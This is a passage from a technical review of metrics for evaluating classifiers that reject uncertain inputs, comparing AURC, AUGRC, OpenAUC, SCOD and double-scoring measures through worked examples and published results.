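The program from Geifman and colleagues treated tied inputs as separate steps. Suppose P gives its top three inputs, one of which is a failure, the same score of 1. No threshold can separate them, but the program would still accept them one at a time in an arbitrary order. P's AURC would be 0.358 if the failure came first, 0.258 if it came second and 0.208 if it came third. P would therefore beat Q, whose AURC is 0.251, only if the failure came third.

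The ConfidNet code did not give the risk-coverage curve a proper endpoint at low coverage. P's three most confident predictions are tied, so the lowest coverage it can reach is 0.3. If the code counts the risk below that point as zero, P's AURC falls to 0.174, and P scores better because it cannot rank those predictions.

Jaeger and colleagues correct both faults by recording one point for each distinct score and extending the curve to zero coverage at the last recorded risk. In the example, the risk is 1/3 when the filter accepts all three tied inputs, so it is also 1/3 at every lower coverage. P's AURC is then 0.274, which is also the average over the three possible orders.

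They also join neighbouring points with straight lines instead of averaging the recorded risks. Without ties, this gives 0.388 for P and 0.231 for Q. The result differs from the plain average by at most 1/(2*N*), which is negligible for thousands of inputs. Using one program for all methods is still best, because handling ties differently can change the result by much more.

### Estimating AURC from a finite test set

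A test set is a sample of the inputs a system could receive. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) define the population AURC, the value AURC would have with unlimited data, in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. If an input is drawn at random and the threshold is set at its confidence, the whole population has a certain selective risk at that threshold, and the population AURC is the average of this risk over all such draws.

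They show that this is the same as averaging every input's loss with a weight that depends on its rank. Let *G* be the share of the population whose confidence is no higher than the input's. The sum of 1/*k* in the earlier weight then becomes the integral of 1/(1 − *u*) from 0 to *G*:

population weight = −ln(1 − *G*)

The weights average 1, and the most confident 37% of inputs have weights above 1. The weight grows without limit as *G* approaches 1.

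An evaluator has to estimate *G* from the input's rank in the test set. Zhou and colleagues study two ways to do this, given here for rank *t* counted from the top:

- The harmonic weight is 1/*t* + 1/(*t* + 1) + … + 1/*N*. Dividing by *N* gives the weight in the ordinary AURC calculation.
- The logarithmic weight is ln((*N* + 1)/*t*). It is always slightly lower, and gives 0.301 for P and 0.232 for Q.

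In small samples, both estimates tend to be too high for inputs with low confidence and too low for those with very high confidence. Errors are also larger for the most confident inputs. The mean squared error of the harmonic weight is about 1/*N* for an input in the middle of the confidence ranking, but it stays near 1.6 for the top input however large the test set is. The total still converges because each input contributes only 1/*N* of its weight.

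Zhou and colleagues prove that the error in AURC shrinks at a rate of √(ln(*N*)/*N*) or faster. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 test inputs reduces this bound by about 45%, compared with 50% for an ordinary average. The proof assumes that the inputs are independent draws from one distribution. A pooled test set can meet this condition if the evaluator treats the chosen mixture as the distribution. But 75 corrupted copies of the same photograph are not independent, so a large set of corrupted images gives a less precise estimate than its size suggests.

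Zhou and colleagues divided test sets into batches of 8 to 1,024 inputs and compared each batch's AURC with that of the full set, using three image datasets and a set of Amazon reviews. Both estimates approached the full value as the batches grew. SELE, an older substitute whose weights decrease linearly from the top rank to the bottom, did not. It was generally too low, and twice its value was often too high.

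SELE was introduced with the claim that twice its value is never below AURC. Zhou and colleagues disprove this with an example of five inputs in which only the most confident is a failure. AURC is then 0.457, while twice the SELE value is 0.400. These results show that SELE is a poor estimate of AURC, but they don't show that it is a poor measure of a filter, because it uses the same weights as AUGRC when predictions are scored only as right or wrong.

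### AURC as a training loss

Because AURC is a weighted average of losses, developers can also train a network to reduce it. Right-or-wrong errors give the training algorithm no direction in which to adjust the network, so Zhou and colleagues replaced them with cross-entropy, a standard loss that grows as the network assigns less probability to the true class. They then trained existing networks for another 30 passes through the data, in batches of 128.

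Training with the logarithmic weights gave an AURC on CIFAR-10 that was 5% to 13% lower than the same training with ordinary cross-entropy, depending on the network. On CIFAR-100 the reduction was about 2% to 5%, and the largest reduction was smaller than the variation between training runs. SELE produced similar improvements on both datasets, so a loss can be useful for training even if it estimates AURC badly. These tests covered only known classes, so they don't show whether such training helps with novel inputs.

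In *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2025) object to the very large weights that AURC gives to the most confident inputs, because the order among those inputs usually means little. They propose a loss that averages selective risk only over thresholds below a chosen confidence level. The weights rise as in AURC up to that level and then stay constant. If the level is the median confidence, no weight exceeds 1.39, whereas the largest weight in ordinary AURC is about 9.7 for 9,000 inputs.

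Their aim is better calibration, so their experiments don't show that the new loss is a better way to evaluate a filter. But an evaluator can get the same limit on the weights by averaging selective risk only over coverages of 50% and above. This is reasonable if the operator would never reject more than half of the inputs and the evaluator fixes the range before comparing methods.

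## Replacing selective risk with generalized risk

In the ten-input example, AURC ranks method Q above method P, although P has the better failure AUROC and the same accuracy. Traub and colleagues consider such a result a fault in AURC. They argue that selective risk suits a single threshold but not an average over all thresholds, and propose averaging generalized risk instead.

### Selective and generalized risk

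Generalized risk counts the same accepted failures as selective risk but divides them by all test inputs, including the rejected ones:

generalized risk = accepted failures / all test inputs = coverage × selective risk

Suppose a system receives 1,000 scans, accepts 600 and gets 12 of those wrong. The selective risk is 12/600, or 2%, which is the relevant figure for a patient whose scan has been accepted. The generalized risk is 12/1,000, or 1.2%, which is the chance that a scan not yet processed will become a silent failure, meaning that the system accepts it and gets it wrong. Traub and colleagues argue that a benchmark covering every threshold should use generalized risk, because nobody yet knows which inputs the system will accept.

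Generalized risk means little without the coverage, since a system that rejects everything has a generalized risk of zero. At equal coverage, the two risks always rank systems the same way, because generalized risk is selective risk multiplied by coverage. P and Q therefore swap ranks only because the areas under the two risk curves weight coverages differently. AURC gives selective risk equal weight at every coverage. AUGRC, the area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage, weights it in proportion to coverage, so selective risk at 90% coverage counts nine times as much as at 10%. Coverages below 10% have a tenth of the total weight in AURC and a hundredth in AUGRC.

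| Coverage | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized risk of P | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Generalized risk of Q | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.17 |

P now ranks first. Its most confident prediction is wrong, which gave it a selective risk of 1 at the lowest coverage but adds only 0.1 to its generalized risk. Joining the points with straight lines, starting from zero, gives an area under the curve of 0.14 for P and 0.15 for Q.

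Traub and colleagues say the curve corresponds to the "error-retention curve" that Malinin and Gales introduced in 2020. SELE, which uses the same weights, was designed as an approximation of AURC that is easier to optimize, according to Zhou and colleagues. Traub and colleagues instead treat the new average as a better measure than AURC.

### Five requirements for a measure

Traub and colleagues base their case on five requirements for any measure that covers all thresholds:

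1. Task alignment: the measure responds to both the classifier's accuracy and the ranking by confidence, since a system can avoid silent failures by making fewer errors or by rejecting more of them.
2. Monotonicity: improving either accuracy or ranking while the other stays fixed improves the measure.
3. Ranking interpretability: ranking quality reflects how many swaps separate the actual order from the best one, as it does in AUROC.
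4. Score flexibility: the measure works with any confidence score, including one from outside the classifier.
5. Error flexibility: the measure can use other definitions of error, such as one that corrects for rare classes or one that scores how well a predicted outline matches an organ.

They find that none of the older measures meets all five.

| Measure | Requirements it fails | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
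| AURC | 2, 3 | A few confident failures can dominate it |
| Excess AURC | 2, 3, 5 | It inherits the faults of AURC |
| Normalized AURC | 2, 3 | It only rescales AURC |
| Failure AUROC | 1, 2, 5 | It ignores accuracy and needs right-or-wrong labels |
| Log-likelihood and Brier score | 2, 4, 5 | They mix ranking with calibration and need class probabilities |
| F1-AUC | 2, 5 | It can get worse as accuracy improves |

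On error flexibility, Traub and colleagues say only that graded errors may increase AURC's excessive weight on confident failures.

F1-AUC comes from later work on error-retention curves. At each threshold, it combines the share of accepted predictions that are correct with the share of correct predictions that the system accepts. Higher values are better. With a perfect ranking, F1-AUC reaches its maximum of 0.71 at an accuracy of about 56%, while a classifier that is always right gets only 0.61.

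Traub and colleagues show that AURC violates monotonicity by ranking 20 predictions with three invented scores. One score has lower accuracy and a lower failure AUROC than another, but a better AURC. Ten inputs are enough to reproduce this. The table adds method R, whose classifier makes errors at ranks 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Failure AUROC | 0.750 | 0.708 | 0.680 |
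| AURC | 0.358 | 0.251 | 0.336 |
| AUGRC, average of the steps | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| AUGRC, straight lines | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.205 |

R is worse than P on both accuracy and failure AUROC, but it has a better AURC because its most confident error is at rank 3 instead of rank 1. R ranks last on AUGRC.

### Deriving the formula

AUGRC depends only on accuracy and failure AUROC when each prediction is either right or wrong. To see why, draw two inputs at random and set the threshold at the first one's confidence. Because that input is random, every coverage is equally likely. AUGRC is therefore the probability that the second input is a failure and scores higher than the first, with ties counted as one half. This can happen in two ways:

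- The first input is correct and the second is a failure, which has probability acc × (1 − acc). The failure then scores higher with probability 1 − failure AUROC.
- Both inputs are failures, which has probability (1 − acc)². The second is equally likely to score higher or lower, so half of this probability counts.

Adding the two cases gives:

AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

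For P, this is 0.25 × 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.14, which matches the straight-line value. Traub and colleagues describe the result as the probability that both inputs are failures, or that one is a failure and scores higher than the other, which is correctly classified. Taken literally, that probability is twice AUGRC (0.28 for P), because either input could set the threshold.

A perfect ranking leaves only the second term, ½(1 − acc)², and an uninformative score gives ½(1 − acc). For both P and Q, these values are 0.08 and 0.20. AUGRC lies between 0 and ½, and it reaches ½ only if every prediction is wrong. Subtracting the perfect-ranking value from AUGRC and dividing by acc × (1 − acc) gives 1 − failure AUROC, whereas normalized AURC still changes with accuracy.

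The formula also shows that AUGRC meets the monotonicity requirement. Its slope is −acc × (1 − acc) with respect to failure AUROC and −[acc × (1 − failure AUROC) + failure AUROC × (1 − acc)] with respect to accuracy. Both slopes are negative for any accuracy between 0 and 1, so increasing either failure AUROC or accuracy lowers AUGRC.

The ratio of the two slopes shows how much accuracy counts relative to failure AUROC, which Jaeger and colleagues had found hard to settle. At an accuracy of 80% and a failure AUROC of 0.90, raising accuracy by one percentage point has the same effect as raising failure AUROC by about 1.6 points. When the earlier training method improves its failure AUROC by adding 100 low-confidence errors, its AUGRC worsens from 0.052 to 0.073.

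On a pooled test set, let *a*, *m* and *n* be the shares of inputs that are correct, misclassified and novel. The formula becomes:

AUGRC = *a* × *m* × [1 − P(correct > misclassified)] + *a* × *n* × [1 − P(correct > novel)] + ½(*m* + *n*)²

AUGRC does not include P(misclassified > novel), the term that gave method B the better outlier AUROC in the earlier comparison. In that comparison, AUGRC is 0.080 for method A and 0.100 for method B, so on average 8% of all inputs become silent failures with method A and 10% with method B.

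When several confidence scores share one classifier, accuracy is fixed, so AUGRC and failure AUROC rank the scores identically. AUGRC is more useful when the classifiers differ or when errors are graded.

### How much each failure counts

A failure at rank *t* is among the accepted inputs at every step from *t* to *N*, which is *N* − *t* + 1 steps. It adds 1/*N* to generalized risk at each of them. Averaging over all *N* steps gives its weight:

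weight of a failure at rank *t* = (*N* − *t* + 1)/*N*²

Traub and colleagues print (*N* − *t* − 1)/*N*² in their appendix. This must be a mistake, because it would give a failure at the last rank a negative weight.

With ten inputs, a failure's weight in AUGRC falls evenly from 0.10 at rank 1 to 0.01 at rank 10. Moving a failure down one place lowers AUGRC by 1/*N*², wherever it starts. Among 9,000 inputs, a failure at rank 1 counts twice as much as one in the middle, compared with about 14 times as much in AURC. On CIFAR-10, the single wrong label that could account for almost a fifth of the softmax baseline's AURC would account for only about 2% of its AUGRC.

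*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) joins the points with straight lines, which reduces each failure's weight by 1/(2*N*²). This can't change the order of scores that share a classifier, because they all have the same number of failures, but it can change a comparison between classifiers. Suppose one classifier makes a single error, at rank 2 of ten, and another makes four, at ranks 7 to 10. The first is better if we average the steps (0.09 against 0.10) but worse if we use straight lines (0.085 against 0.080). With thousands of inputs, the difference between the two methods is tiny.

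Tied inputs each get the average weight of the ranks they occupy. If P gave its top three inputs the same score, its straight-line AUGRC would be 0.13.

### Does the choice of measure change the ranking?

Traub and colleagues tested this on FD-Shifts with 13 confidence scores and six training datasets. They drew 500 bootstrap samples from each dataset's ordinary test images, sampling at random with replacement and keeping each sample the same size as the test set. They averaged each score's results over several trained networks, usually five, ranked the 13 scores on every sample, and averaged the ranks. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the six datasets.

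They also compared every pair of scores with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one score tends to do better than the other across the samples. The Holm correction kept the chance of any false positive at 5% for each combination of dataset and measure. Rankings were stable under both measures, so random variation in the test images is unlikely to explain the changes. But all the samples came from the same test images and few trained networks, so the tests don't measure how the rankings would vary with new data or new training runs.

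Some of the changes in ranking come from tuning. In the main comparison, Traub and colleagues chose the DeepGamblers payoff and the use of dropout separately for each measure. On BREEDS, predictive entropy from a DeepGamblers network then ranked seventh by AURC and second by AUGRC. With the same settings for both measures, it ranked first by AURC and second by AUGRC. On CIFAR-100 with house numbers as novel inputs, ordinary predictive entropy ranked twelfth by AURC and fourth by AUGRC with separate tuning, but fourth by both with shared settings.

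With shared settings and the original test sets, the top three scores were the same under both measures on four of the six datasets, all except CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The measure therefore affects both which version of a method a developer chooses and how that version ranks, and the headline result combines the two effects.

The clearest example compares the DeepGamblers abstain score with the predictive entropy averaged over dropout runs on CIFAR-10, where the shared settings make no difference. DeepGamblers has the more accurate classifier and ranks failures better, but AURC places it eighth and dropout entropy fifth. AUGRC places DeepGamblers third and dropout entropy seventh, with values of 4.40 and 4.73 (multiplied by 1,000).

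Traub and colleagues traced the disagreement to a few confident failures. The DeepGamblers classifier made 446 errors, and the four most confident of them caused the first four peaks in its selective risk, all within the most confident 27% of predictions. They found that the most confident failures of both methods were on highly ambiguous or wrongly labelled images, and suggest that AURC may therefore amplify label noise. AUGRC still counts a mislabelled image as a failure, but gives it less influence than AURC does.

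### Should confident errors count more?

AURC's weights have a rationale. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as the expected selective risk at a target coverage chosen uniformly at random.

AURC also improves whenever a failure moves down the ranking, or becomes a correct prediction while everything else stays the same. It fails the monotonicity requirement only if ranking quality should be measured by failure AUROC. Traub and colleagues build that assumption into their third requirement, under which a swap at the top of the ranking matters as much as a swap at the bottom. Someone who cares more about the top can reasonably reject that assumption.

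In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) study classifiers that flag malicious Android apps and must cope as malware changes from month to month. They considered AUGRC but chose excess AURC as their main measure of ranking because it emphasizes confident errors at low coverage. The two measures ordered the methods similarly, with a correlation of 0.91 between the rankings.

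Their simulated filter gives less support to this choice. It aims to send analysts 400 apps a month, an average of 11.7% of arrivals, so its coverage is about 88%. At that coverage, errors at the very top of the ranking and in the middle are equally harmful silent failures. The selective risk among the top few percent matters only if the operator might later accept far fewer apps.

Other systems do use only the most confident predictions. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines tools that suggest diagnoses for rare diseases and might endorse their first suggestion in only 10% of cases. For ultra-rare diseases, the first suggestion from one tool, Exomiser, was right in 13.3% of all cases. Among the 10% of cases with the largest gap between the top two scores, it was right in 29.0%.

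In such a system, the order of the other 90% of cases doesn't matter. But coverages above 10% make up 99% of the weight in AUGRC and 90% in AURC, so selective risk at 10% coverage is a better measure than either. Jiang and colleagues also recommend first checking whether the target is achievable. Selective accuracy can't exceed overall accuracy divided by coverage. The small language models they tested were right in at most 4.6% of ultra-rare cases, so even a perfect ranking couldn't raise their selective accuracy above 46% at 10% coverage.

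AUGRC is a better metric than AURC for systems that accept most of their inputs and for general benchmarks not tied to a particular use. Where confident errors are more harmful, perhaps because nobody double-checks them, giving them more weight directly is clearer than using AURC, because AURC's extra weight depends on an error's rank in the test set and not on the harm it does.

### Averaging over coverages that nobody would use

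Both areas include coverage levels that an operator would never choose. No hospital would buy a system that rejects 95% of its scans, and a system that accepts everything doesn't need a confidence score. Traub and colleagues reply that evaluators can use a partial AUGRC to exclude ranges of coverage or risk known to be irrelevant.

The range of coverages can determine which method ranks first. Averaged over coverages from 0.6 to 1.0, generalized risk is 0.22 for P and 0.28 for Q, so P ranks first. From 0.1 to 0.6, it is 0.10 for P and 0.083 for Q, so Q ranks first. Unlike the full area, a partial area can't be computed from accuracy and failure AUROC alone. If the partial area begins at a coverage of 0.6, every failure in the most confident 60% of inputs has the same weight, which further reduces the influence of mislabelled images with the highest confidence.

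Researchers have also used partial areas for the ordinary risk-coverage curve. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) reports one that ends at a coverage determined by the classifier's performance. This area includes only the lower coverages, so it would not suit an operator who accepts most inputs. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) reproduces an earlier comparison of ways to tell whether a language model's answer is right. The original study didn't state the range of its area, so the reproduction calculates both the full area and one that stops at 73.7% coverage. The original's main claim failed overall with both ranges, but for one combination of model and dataset it held only with the shorter range. Evaluators should therefore state the range they use.

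Even a carefully chosen area under the curve can hide how a method performs at the coverage an operator will use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a method that had a better area than the alternative and performed better at coverages of 50% to 70%, but worse at 80%. An operator accepting 80% of inputs should therefore have chosen the alternative.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, avoid this by reporting, at each coverage, the gap between the best accuracy that any ranking of the same predictions could reach and the accuracy achieved. At a coverage of 0.1, this gap is 1 for P and 0 for Q. At 0.7, it is 0 for P, because P has already accepted all six correct predictions, and 0.14 for Q. Averaging the gap over all coverages gives excess AURC, but the separate values show an operator at which coverages each method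 works well.

### Graded errors, unequal costs and labelling

AUGRC has not replaced AURC. *ShiftGuard* (November 2026), a study of image classifiers, still reports AURC, along with failure AUROC and selective risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both AURC and AUGRC. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) reports AURC and the coverage a system can reach at a chosen level of risk.

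Some newer work uses AUGRC with errors that fall between 0 and 1. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) has a language model answer each question several times and averages the correctness of its answers. A question answered correctly in three of five attempts has an error of 0.4, which AUGRC can use directly. To calculate an AUROC for the same data, the study has to label each question right or wrong, using a cut-off of 0.5 on its average correctness.

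In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that Traub and colleagues only partly account for some mistakes being worse than others, because they allow other error functions but build their argument and experiments around selective classification. UtilityBench has 15,000 questions for language models, each with its own penalty for a wrong answer. Language models judged which mistakes would do the most and least harm, and the researchers checked a selection of these judgments against people's. A correct answer earns 1 point, as does refusing a question that can't be answered. A wrong answer loses the question's penalty, and refusing a question that has an answer loses 2 points.

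Their measure, UtilityAUC, keeps the responses with the highest confidence, replaces the rest with refusals, and averages the points as the number kept rises from none to all. Mistakes made with higher confidence count more, and the weight falls linearly down the confidence ranking, as in AUGRC. The points also imply a different threshold for each question. The model should answer when its chance of being right is at least 40% if a wrong answer loses 4 points, and at least 85% if it loses 19.

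Three of the language models in the study answered about 61% of the answerable questions correctly, but their UtilityAUC values were 0.748, 0.757 and 0.820. Models with similar accuracy can therefore still differ greatly in UtilityAUC. These results do not show that the models rank their answers differently, because the main comparison gives every answer a confidence of 1 and every refusal a confidence of 0, and so measures only when the models refuse.

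A practical drawback of AUGRC is that comparing systems with it can require many labels. When two systems predict the same classes, their accuracies are equal whatever the true labels are, so comparing accuracy needs no labels. Comparing AUGRC does need labels, because each system may give a different weight to the same error. Kuboyama made 108 comparisons on nine datasets, and in 96 of them, labelling 20% of the inputs was provably too little to identify the better system. The smallest sufficient set averaged 56% to 57% of the inputs.

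For pretrained image classifiers, finding the confidence score with the lowest AUGRC required 68% to 91% of 10,000 labels. Accepting any score whose AUGRC was within 0.0005 of the lowest reduced this to 50% to 67%. However, DeepGamblers and dropout entropy differ by only 0.00033 on CIFAR-10, which is less than that tolerance. An evaluator who wants to detect differences this small should therefore expect to label most of the known-class inputs.

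## Measures that treat known and novel inputs differently

AURC and AUGRC pool all failures, so a misclassified input counts the same as a novel one. Other measures calculate one rate on the known-class inputs and another on the novel ones, then combine the rates into a single number. Depending on how they do this, rejecting a misclassified input can improve a filter's score a lot or not at all.

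### The open-set curve and OpenAUC

Open-set recognition has its own curve, which Akshay Dhamija and colleagues introduced in 2018. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, use it to compare 15 systems. At each threshold it plots two rates against each other:

- correct classification rate = known-class inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly / all known-class inputs
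- false positive rate = accepted novel inputs / all novel inputs

In the ape-versus-bear example, five of the six photographs show known classes. At a threshold of 0.80, the system accepts the chimpanzee and the brown bear, so the correct classification rate is 2/5 and the false positive rate is 0. At 0.65, it also accepts the misclassified bear seen from behind. Neither rate changes, because this input is neither correctly classified nor novel. At 0.60, it also accepts the foggy bear and the meerkat, and the rates become 3/5 and 1. The curve always ends at the classifier's accuracy on known classes.

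Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *OpenAUC*, propose the area under this curve as a single measure. They show that it equals a probability: draw one known-class input and one novel input, and count the pair if the classifier labels the known input correctly and also gives it the higher confidence. Splitting this into its two conditions gives:

OpenAUC = accuracy × P(correct > novel)

For the six photographs, OpenAUC is 3/5 × 2.5/3, or 0.5. This product is also the first term of the outlier AUROC. OpenAUC leaves out the second term, which rewarded confidence in wrong answers, but it doesn't penalize that confidence either. Moving a misclassified input up or down the ranking never changes the score. Methods A and B from the earlier comparison both score 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72, although B accepts about twice as many misclassified inputs.

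OpenAUC is still better than adding or multiplying accuracy and outlier AUROC, as Wang and colleagues show with an argument about swapped scores. Suppose a correctly labelled bear scores 0.9, a novel meerkat 0.7 and a misclassified bear 0.5. If the two bears swap scores, accuracy and outlier AUROC both stay at 0.5, but OpenAUC falls from 0.5 to 0. It falls only because the correctly labelled bear now scores below the meerkat. If both bears had scored above the meerkat, the swap would not have changed OpenAUC either.

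Extra classification errors also can't improve OpenAUC. Each correct prediction adds to the total according to how many novel inputs it outscores, and a wrong prediction adds nothing.

OpenAUC's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the share of novel inputs, so copying every novel image ten times wouldn't change its value. The drawback is that its ranking of scores stays the same even when the best choice depends on that share. Of scores E and F, which swapped places at 160 novel inputs, F always has the higher OpenAUC (0.72 against 0.64), although an operator who expects hardly any novel inputs should choose E.

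Bisgin and colleagues object to using the area under the curve at all. One reason is that some methods give many inputs a score of exactly 1, so no threshold can produce a very low false positive rate, and the curves of different methods start at different points. Counting ties as one half solves this, because it is equivalent to drawing a straight line from the curve's first point to the origin. It is harder to answer their other objection, that an operator has to choose one threshold, usually to meet a limit on false positives, and the area is a poor guide to performance at that threshold.

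They therefore read the curve at fixed false positive rates. In one of their tests, a network classifies dog breeds, and the novel images show things like vehicles and food. The network was also trained to spread its probability evenly over the breeds when given images of other four-legged animals. The table compares two scores for this network. OpenMax models how far each class's features usually lie from the class average and lowers the confidence of inputs that lie unusually far from it.

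| Score | Outlier AUROC | Correct classification rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% | At 1% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 97.9% | 21.1% | 49.6% | 67.3% |
| OpenMax | 95.4% | 36.2% | 58.6% | 67.2% |

The maximum logit has the best outlier AUROC of all 15 systems in this test. But an operator who can tolerate only one novel image in a thousand would get far more correct answers with OpenMax. Wang and colleagues recognize this problem for applications such as self-driving and suggest computing a partial OpenAUC over the relevant false positive rates.

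### Risk against the share of known inputs accepted

Unlike OpenAUC, the measure that Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, use does penalize accepted errors on known classes. (The title abbreviates "selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data".) At each threshold they calculate:

risk = (1 − *c*) × error rate among accepted known-class inputs + *c* × share of novel inputs accepted

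The weight *c*, between 0 and 1, sets the relative penalty for accepting novel inputs. A curve shows this risk at each true-positive rate, which here means the share of known-class inputs accepted, whether or not the classifier labels them correctly. The final score is the area under this curve, and lower is better.

This area is simpler than it looks. Averaging the first part over all true-positive rates gives AURC on the known classes. The second part plots one axis of the ordinary ROC curve against the other, so its area is one minus the outlier AUROC. Therefore:

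area = (1 − *c*) × AURC on known classes + *c* × (1 − outlier AUROC)

The published results fit this formula. For an ImageNet classifier with the softmax baseline, AURC is 6.95%, and the outlier AUROC is 72.09% on SSB-hard, a set of novel classes that are hard to tell from ImageNet's. At *c* = 0.5 the formula gives 17.43%, which is the reported area. (The definition also lets a filter accept more known inputs than required if this lowers the risk, but that hardly changes the results.)

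The measure is therefore a weighted average of two separate figures, and like the outlier AUROC, it rewards confidence in wrong answers. If the scores of methods A and B follow the bell curves assumed earlier, AURC on known classes is about 0.05 for A and 0.11 for B. At *c* = 0.5, the weighted average is about 0.11 for A and 0.12 for B, so A ranks first. When *c* exceeds about 0.55, B ranks first even though it is the worse filter.

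This happens because wrong predictions count towards the true-positive rate. To accept 800 of 1,000 known-class inputs, A accepts 726 correct predictions and 74 errors, while B accepts 678 and 122. B's extra errors count towards the 800, so its threshold can be higher, and it accepts 22% of novel inputs compared with A's 31%. B would lose this advantage if both had to accept the same number of correct predictions. An evaluator can avoid the problem by plotting risk against the share of correct predictions accepted.

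Like OpenAUC, the area doesn't depend on the share of novel inputs, because each of its parts uses only one of the two groups. Franc and colleagues chose it for this reason, arguing that the share is unknown in practice and often changes over time. The evaluator still has to choose *c*, but needs only the costs to do so.

They also prove that the best filter for this risk adds the probability that the classifier is wrong to a multiple of the likelihood ratio between novel and known inputs, then rejects the inputs with the highest sums. On SSB-hard, the softmax baseline alone had an area of 17.4%, an estimated likelihood ratio alone had 14.1%, and their sum had 6.1%. The estimate came from a model trained on half of the SSB-hard images, so developers can't normally get one like it. With settings not tuned on the test data, combining softmax with standard outlier scores lowered the area to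 17.0% at best. The measure can thus show a large benefit from a second source of information, but the standard scores provided little on this dataset.

### Two thresholds: DS-F1 and DS-AURC

Li, Sha and colleagues score familiarity and confidence separately, and accept a prediction only if both scores reach their thresholds. The "DS" in their measures stands for "double scoring".

Their DS-F1 combines precision, the share of accepted predictions that are correct, with recall, the share of all known-class inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly. For any pair of thresholds, the F1 score is:

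F1 = 2 × accepted correct predictions / (all accepted inputs + all known-class inputs)

DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. Suppose a system receiving 1,000 known-class inputs accepts 600 correctly classified, 60 misclassified and 90 novel inputs. Its F1 is (2 × 600)/(750 + 1,000), or 0.69. A perfect filter can reach 1 only if the classifier makes no errors. At the 77.3% accuracy of the standard CIFAR-100 network in these tests, the maximum is 0.87.

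F1 stays the same if the filter accepts one more novel input and one fewer misclassified input. Wang and colleagues see this as a defect in F-scores for open-set recognition, since a system could accept every novel input without lowering its score, provided it rejects enough misclassified ones. When both count as failures, this exchange is harmless, because one silent failure replaces another. Their objection applies only if accepting a novel input is worse than accepting a misclassified one, and in that case the evaluator should weight the two errors differently.

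For DS-AURC, Li, Sha and colleagues count coverage on known-class inputs only, but count accepted failures of both kinds in the risk:

- coverage = accepted known-class inputs / all known-class inputs
- risk = (accepted misclassified inputs + accepted novel inputs) / all accepted inputs

Several pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage but different risks. DS-AURC takes the lowest risk at each coverage and averages these minimums. In practice, a program evaluates a grid of threshold pairs, groups the results into narrow bands of coverage and keeps the lowest risk in each band.

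Suppose that six photographs have these two scores.

| Photograph | Outcome | Familiarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Right | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Brown bear | Right | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Bear in fog | Right | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Bear seen from behind | Misclassified | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| Meerkat | Novel | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| House number | Novel | 0.2 | 0.95 |

If the system uses confidence alone, it must also accept the house number to accept three of the four known-class photographs, so the risk is 1/4. If it uses familiarity alone, the three it accepts include the bear seen from behind, so the risk is 1/3. With both thresholds at 0.6, the system accepts exactly the three correct predictions, and the risk is zero. The next table repeats this comparison for every coverage.

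| Coverage of known inputs | Risk with confidence alone | Risk with familiarity alone | Lowest risk with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/4 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 4/4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Average** | **0.40** | **0.15** | **0.06** |

Counting coverage this way removes the high minimum that novel inputs impose on ordinary AURC. A filter can reach full coverage without accepting any novel inputs, so a perfect filter would score only about 28 (after multiplying by 1,000) with the CIFAR-100 network, however many novel images the test contained.

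But DS-AURC has the same flaw as the true-positive rate, because it counts accepted errors as coverage. With 1,000 known and 1,000 novel inputs, and 80% of the known ones accepted, method B has a risk of 33% and method A has 35%. B again looks better even though it delivers fewer correct predictions. DS-F1 avoids this because its recall counts only correct predictions.

### Cross-entropy against CutMix

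In the separate tests, the CIFAR-100 network trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss, did better on known classes, while the one trained with CutMix, which pastes parts of training images into each other, did better on handwritten digits. When Li, Sha and colleagues applied DS-F1 and DS-AURC to the same images, the cross-entropy network scored better on both. They measured confidence with the softmax baseline and familiarity with KLM, which compares an input's class probabilities with the typical pattern for each class.

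Their wider results show that this conclusion depends on the familiarity score. The table gives DS-AURC (multiplied by 1,000) for near and far novel images. The softmax baseline measures confidence in every case.

| Familiarity score | Near, cross-entropy | Near, CutMix | Far, cross-entropy | Far, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 202 | 258 | 368 | 427 |
| KLM | 199 | 247 | 351 | 391 |
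| OpenMax | 202 | 248 | 366 | 350 |
| Nearest neighbour | 197 | 217 | 335 | 312 |

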